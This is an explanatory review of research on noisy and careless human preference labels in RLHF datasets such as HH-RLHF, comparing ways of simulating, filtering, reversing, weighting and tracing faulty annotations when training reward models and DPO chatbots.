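Researchers don't agree on how noisy real data are. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) flagged 39 per cent of HH-RLHF, while *Two Minds Better Than One* puts the noise at roughly 20 to 30 per cent. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025), people checked 100 random labels from the helpfulness section of HH-RLHF and judged 13 to be wrong and 18 to be ties. Some of the spread must come from how each method treats close pairs, where neither label is clearly wrong.

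### Which careless annotators have researchers simulated?

Random flips resemble coin-tossing much more than they resemble a fixed habit. The convention goes back at least to Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a set of tests for robots and simulated animals that learn from comparisons. Besides a perfect teacher, it includes five flawed ones:

| Simulated teacher | What it does |
|---|---|
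| Noisy | Chooses with Bradley–Terry probabilities |
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time |
| Short-sighted | Gives more weight to the end of a clip |
| Skipping | Declines to answer when both clips are bad |
| Indifferent | Calls similar clips equal |

Teachers that gave noisy or mistaken labels often led to poor performance. On a difficult walking task, however, teachers that skipped some comparisons or called some ties produced better agents than the perfect teacher, which had to choose every time.

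Later work continued to model human error with the mistaken teacher. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) used it to test a method that ignores labels to which the reward model assigns low probability and reverses those with the lowest. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) likewise tested its methods with 0, 20 and 40 per cent of labels flipped.

A small study by Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, came closest to simulating the habits auditors look for. They had a language model play 14 characters, such as a child and a professor, who rated 2,000 replies from 0 to 10. They then replaced some characters with flawed versions. Some of these rated up to 2 points too high or too low, some added random noise, and some squeezed their ratings into the range from 2 to 8. Finally,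 they trained a small model to predict the resulting ratings from the scores of ten AI judges.

The model explained about 57 per cent of the variation with clean ratings, and still more than 50 per cent when 30 per cent of the ratings were noisy. The figure fell below 40 per cent when half of the ratings were shifted or squeezed.

This doesn't prove that squeezed ratings would harm a reward model more than noise. Moving every rating proportionally towards the middle keeps the replies in the same order, but the measure used here penalises predictions for being on the wrong scale. A reward model trained on comparisons might learn almost the same ranking.

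None of these experiments included an annotator who always gives the same answer or one who uses only the ends of the scale. The effects of constant answers on reward models are therefore known mainly from calculation.

### What is removing annotators worth?

The same calculation gives a rough estimate of how much a filter helps. In the earlier example, a check reduces the pool from 1,000 annotators, 150 of them careless, to 882, of whom 75 are careless.

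| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Careless share | 15% | 8.5% |
| Equivalent number of careful annotators | 723 | 738 |
| Learned gap when the true gap is 2 | 1.54 | 1.72 |
| False gap if the careless all favour one of two equal systems | 0.30 | 0.17 |

If careless annotators answer at random, the filter hardly increases the amount of information, because it also removes careful ones. It helps far more when careless annotators share a habit that favours one system, because it then nearly halves the bias. So before removing anyone, a developer should check whether the flagged answers push the scores in a particular direction.

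Cai and Li tested filtering on simulated chatbot users. In each test, 400 users gave 50 answers each, comparing replies from a stronger and a weaker model. An attentive user should prefer the stronger model more often than a careless user does. Cai and Li used this to estimate each user's attentiveness and kept the most attentive 80 per cent. They then trained a chatbot with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

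In the tests where a fifth of users were mostly careless, filtering raised the chatbot's win rate against its untrained version from 63 to 67 per cent with one set of prompts and from 67 to 73 per cent with another. When the replies came from two equally good models, filtering made no difference, although removing the truly careless users would have raised the win rate from 59 to 67 per cent. The method would also rate real users with unusual tastes as inattentive if they often preferred the weaker model's replies.

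### Removing or reversing single answers

Many datasets don't identify annotators, so developers have to judge each annotation separately. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 methods for doing this on four datasets. For each method, Yeh and Li trained Llama3-8B with DPO on the original and the cleaned data, then used a separate reward model to score the resulting chatbots' replies.

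The method that worked best overall uses six existing reward models to pick the better reply and removes the comparison if most of their picks differ from the label. The table shows the average scores for this method and for a version that reverses the label instead.

| Dataset | No cleaning | Removing | Reversing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
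| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing the rejected comparisons helped on all four datasets, while reversing their labels helped on only one. When Yeh and Li read a sample of the rejected HelpSteer2 comparisons, they found many vague prompts and greetings, to which both replies were generic or made up. Reversing the label can't fix these comparisons. Much of the improvement from removal may also have come from dropping bad prompts rather than bad annotations.

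The scores are also partly circular, because reward models selected the labels to remove and another reward model, which may favour the same responses, scored the result. Yeh and Li acknowledge they can't tell how many correct labels each method removed.

They also report that, with the best method, the chatbot trained on cleaned data won or tied against the one trained on the original data 65 to 77 per cent of the time. This "win-tie rate" is a generous measure, because two equally good chatbots that tie 30 per cent of the time would each score 65 per cent.

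Yeh and Li suggest that removing 20 to 30 per cent of the data works best, but the best share depends on the dataset and the measure. With one method, removing any share of UltraFeedback between 10 and 40 per cent lowered the average score, and removing more lowered it further.

In an earlier study, *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (2024), Yeh, Tao and colleagues reversed some labels and removed other comparisons. They compared HH-RLHF's labels with the preferences of eight reward models, and all eight disagreed with 7 per cent of the labels. They reversed those labels and removed harmlessness comparisons in which only one to three of the models agreed with the annotator. A chatbot trained on the resulting dataset, HH-Clean, won or tied on 77 of 100 prompts against one trained on the original data.

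They also report that accuracy rose from 72 to 83 per cent. But they seem to have tested each model on data from its own version of the dataset, and a cleaned test set is easier to predict.

*RLTHF* (2025) reversed far more labels, 25 per cent of HH-RLHF and 20 per cent of a summary dataset, wherever a model disagreed with the annotator. Chatbots trained on the reversed labels improved more than those trained on the originals. Together with Yeh and Li's result, this suggests that reversing labels can work on HH-RLHF but is a poor general rule.

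### Weighting annotators by reliability

Instead of deciding whom to remove, a developer can give reliable annotators more influence. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, do this in three steps:

1. They use Dawid and Skene's procedure to estimate the right answer to each comparison (first reply, second reply or tie) and each annotator's error rates. They drop the comparisons whose estimated answer is a tie.
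2. They score each annotator's reliability as the average probability of giving the right answer, taken over the three possible right answers.
3. They train with DPO or a similar method, giving more weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators agree.

An annotator who always gives the same answer scores 1/3, because they are always right when that is the correct answer and always wrong for the other two possible answers. An annotator who picks at random also scores 1/3. The average score on MultiPref was 0.646, so in step 3 a careless annotator still has about half as much influence as a typical one. Step 1 handles careless annotators better, because Dawid and Skene's procedure stops counting their answers.

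The table shows how often the trained models beat an older version of GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult questions, according to a language-model judge.

| Model and dataset | Before training | DPO | DPO with weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MultiPref | 36.9% | 43.7% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MultiPref | 74.4% | 78.2% | 77.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, HelpSteer2 | 36.9% | 35.0% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HelpSteer2 | 74.4% | 74.8% | 76.9% |

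The gains are modest, and one result got worse. The largest improvement came with SimPO, a variant of DPO. SimPO had lowered Llama's result on HelpSteer2 to 6.1 per cent, and the new method raised it to 26.1 per cent, still well below where it started.

It isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from knowing which annotators are reliable. The procedure classed 29 per cent of MultiPref comparisons as ties, against 12 per cent for a simple vote, which left far fewer disputed pairs for training. When Huang and colleagues simply dropped the comparisons that annotators felt least confident about, Llama reached 45.2 per cent, about half of the improvement.

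HelpSteer2 gives another reason for doubt. It has no annotator IDs, so the researchers made up six annotators, treating everyone who gave the first listed answer to a comparison as one annotator, everyone who gave the second as another, and so on. If the method works with these, identifying real annotators may not be essential.

Huang and colleagues also found that most MultiPref annotators with very low reliability scores (below 0.4) had labelled too few comparisons for a stable estimate. Banning everyone below 0.4 would therefore mainly have removed people whose reliability was still largely unknown. A safer method is to start each annotator's score near the average and let it move away as they label more comparisons.

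Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, had earlier weighted the labels of simulated annotators teaching virtual robots. Their method gives more weight to annotators whose choices tend to vary with other people's. Someone who always gives the same answer would get a weight of zero because their choices don't vary, although Chhan and colleagues didn't simulate anyone like that. The weighted labels had a lower error rate than a majority vote in about 90 per cent of 300 simulated crowds, mostly by less than four percentage points. Every annotator had to judge every pair, which would be too expensive for most real projects.

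### Tracing a reward model's errors to labels

Min and colleagues start from the reward model's mistakes and look for the labels that caused them. They use influence functions, which estimate how the model's error on a small set of trusted comparisons would change if one training label counted slightly more:

influence = −g_trusted · H⁻¹ · g_label

g_label is the direction in which the model's error on that label rises fastest, and g_trusted is the same for the trusted comparisons. H describes how sharply the training error curves, and so how far one label can move the model. A positive influence means that the label makes the model worse on the trusted set.

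To test the method, Min and colleagues flipped 6.6 per cent of 15,000 HH-RLHF labels to favour longer replies and, in a second test, 4.2 per cent to favour flattering ones. They measured how well influence separated the flipped labels from the rest, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Influence scored 0.80 for length and 0.71 for flattery, compared with about 0.6 for other statistical detectors.

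They also had people check the 100 original labels with the most harmful influence on the length test. The checkers judged 47 of these labels wrong, compared with 13 of the 100 random labels, so this is a useful way to choose labels for review. But they judged 38 of the suspicious labels correct, so removing all 100 automatically would be a mistake.

The trusted set can be as small as 50 comparisons, but it has to resemble the training data and target the suspected bias. When Min and colleagues drew the set from HelpSteer2 instead, the score fell to 0.62.

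An auditor can use influence functions without annotator IDs, but IDs would make them more useful. If an annotator chooses at random, about half of their labels are right by luck and look harmless individually, so an auditor would do better to average the influence of each annotator's labels.

### Modelling the errors during training

If a developer knows how many labels are careless, they can reverse the formula at the start of this section:

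σ(Δ) = (P(A chosen) − ρ/2) / (1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.2 and 80.5 per cent of labels for A, this gives 88 per cent and recovers the true gap of 2. But the correction is sensitive to the estimate of ρ. Assuming 30 per cent careless labels would give a gap of 2.67, and assuming 40 per cent would give a probability above 1.

A more detailed model estimates how often each annotator answers carelessly and which answer they tend to give when they do, as MACE does. If an annotator habitually picks the reply on the left, the model can give those choices less weight and still learn from the times they pick the reply on the right. This requires a record of where each reply was displayed and many answers from each annotator.

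*When Human Preferences Flip* estimates the chance of a flipped label from features of each comparison, without modelling annotators, and updates that estimate while training the chatbot. *Two Minds Better Than One* trains two reward models that check each other's data, so that neither learns only from its own mistakes. With 40 per cent of labels flipped, this raised average accuracy to 68.2 per cent, 5.4 points above an ordinary reward model's.

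Developers can also correct a known bias after training. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traced several biases in reward models to patterns in their training data and then trained the models further on examples designed to counter those patterns. This reduced the average mismatch with human preferences by 6.9 per cent.

### Collecting the answers again

No adjustment can recover a judgement an annotator never made. If the only rating of a reply comes from someone who rated everything 4, the developer has to collect a new rating or do without one.

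New ratings cost money, so it makes sense to collect them first where they are most likely to change the result. Yeh and colleagues suggest asking annotators to recheck labels that every reward model disagrees with, and assigning more people to comparisons on which the reward models are split. They also recommend a "both are bad" option. When people relabelled a sample of HH-RLHF for them with that option, they judged both replies bad in many harmlessness comparisons, where the original annotators had been forced to choose arbitrarily.

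*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) similarly recommends an "unsure" option that annotators can choose without penalty. Frequent use of it would suggest that items or criteria are unclear. The paper also advises developers to avoid time pressure, replace broad terms such as "high quality" with specific criteria and examples, and ask only whether a greeting is acceptable rather than have people score it on a fine scale. *B-Pref* offers some support for letting people decline to choose, but only from simulations with skipping and indifferent teachers.

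Asking annotators for written reasons is a less reliable safeguard than it seems. Wu had 50 people choose between chatbot replies and explain their choices, but on 200 occasions secretly presented the reply they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They missed the swap 91 per cent of the time, and their explanations were as long as usual and took as long to write.
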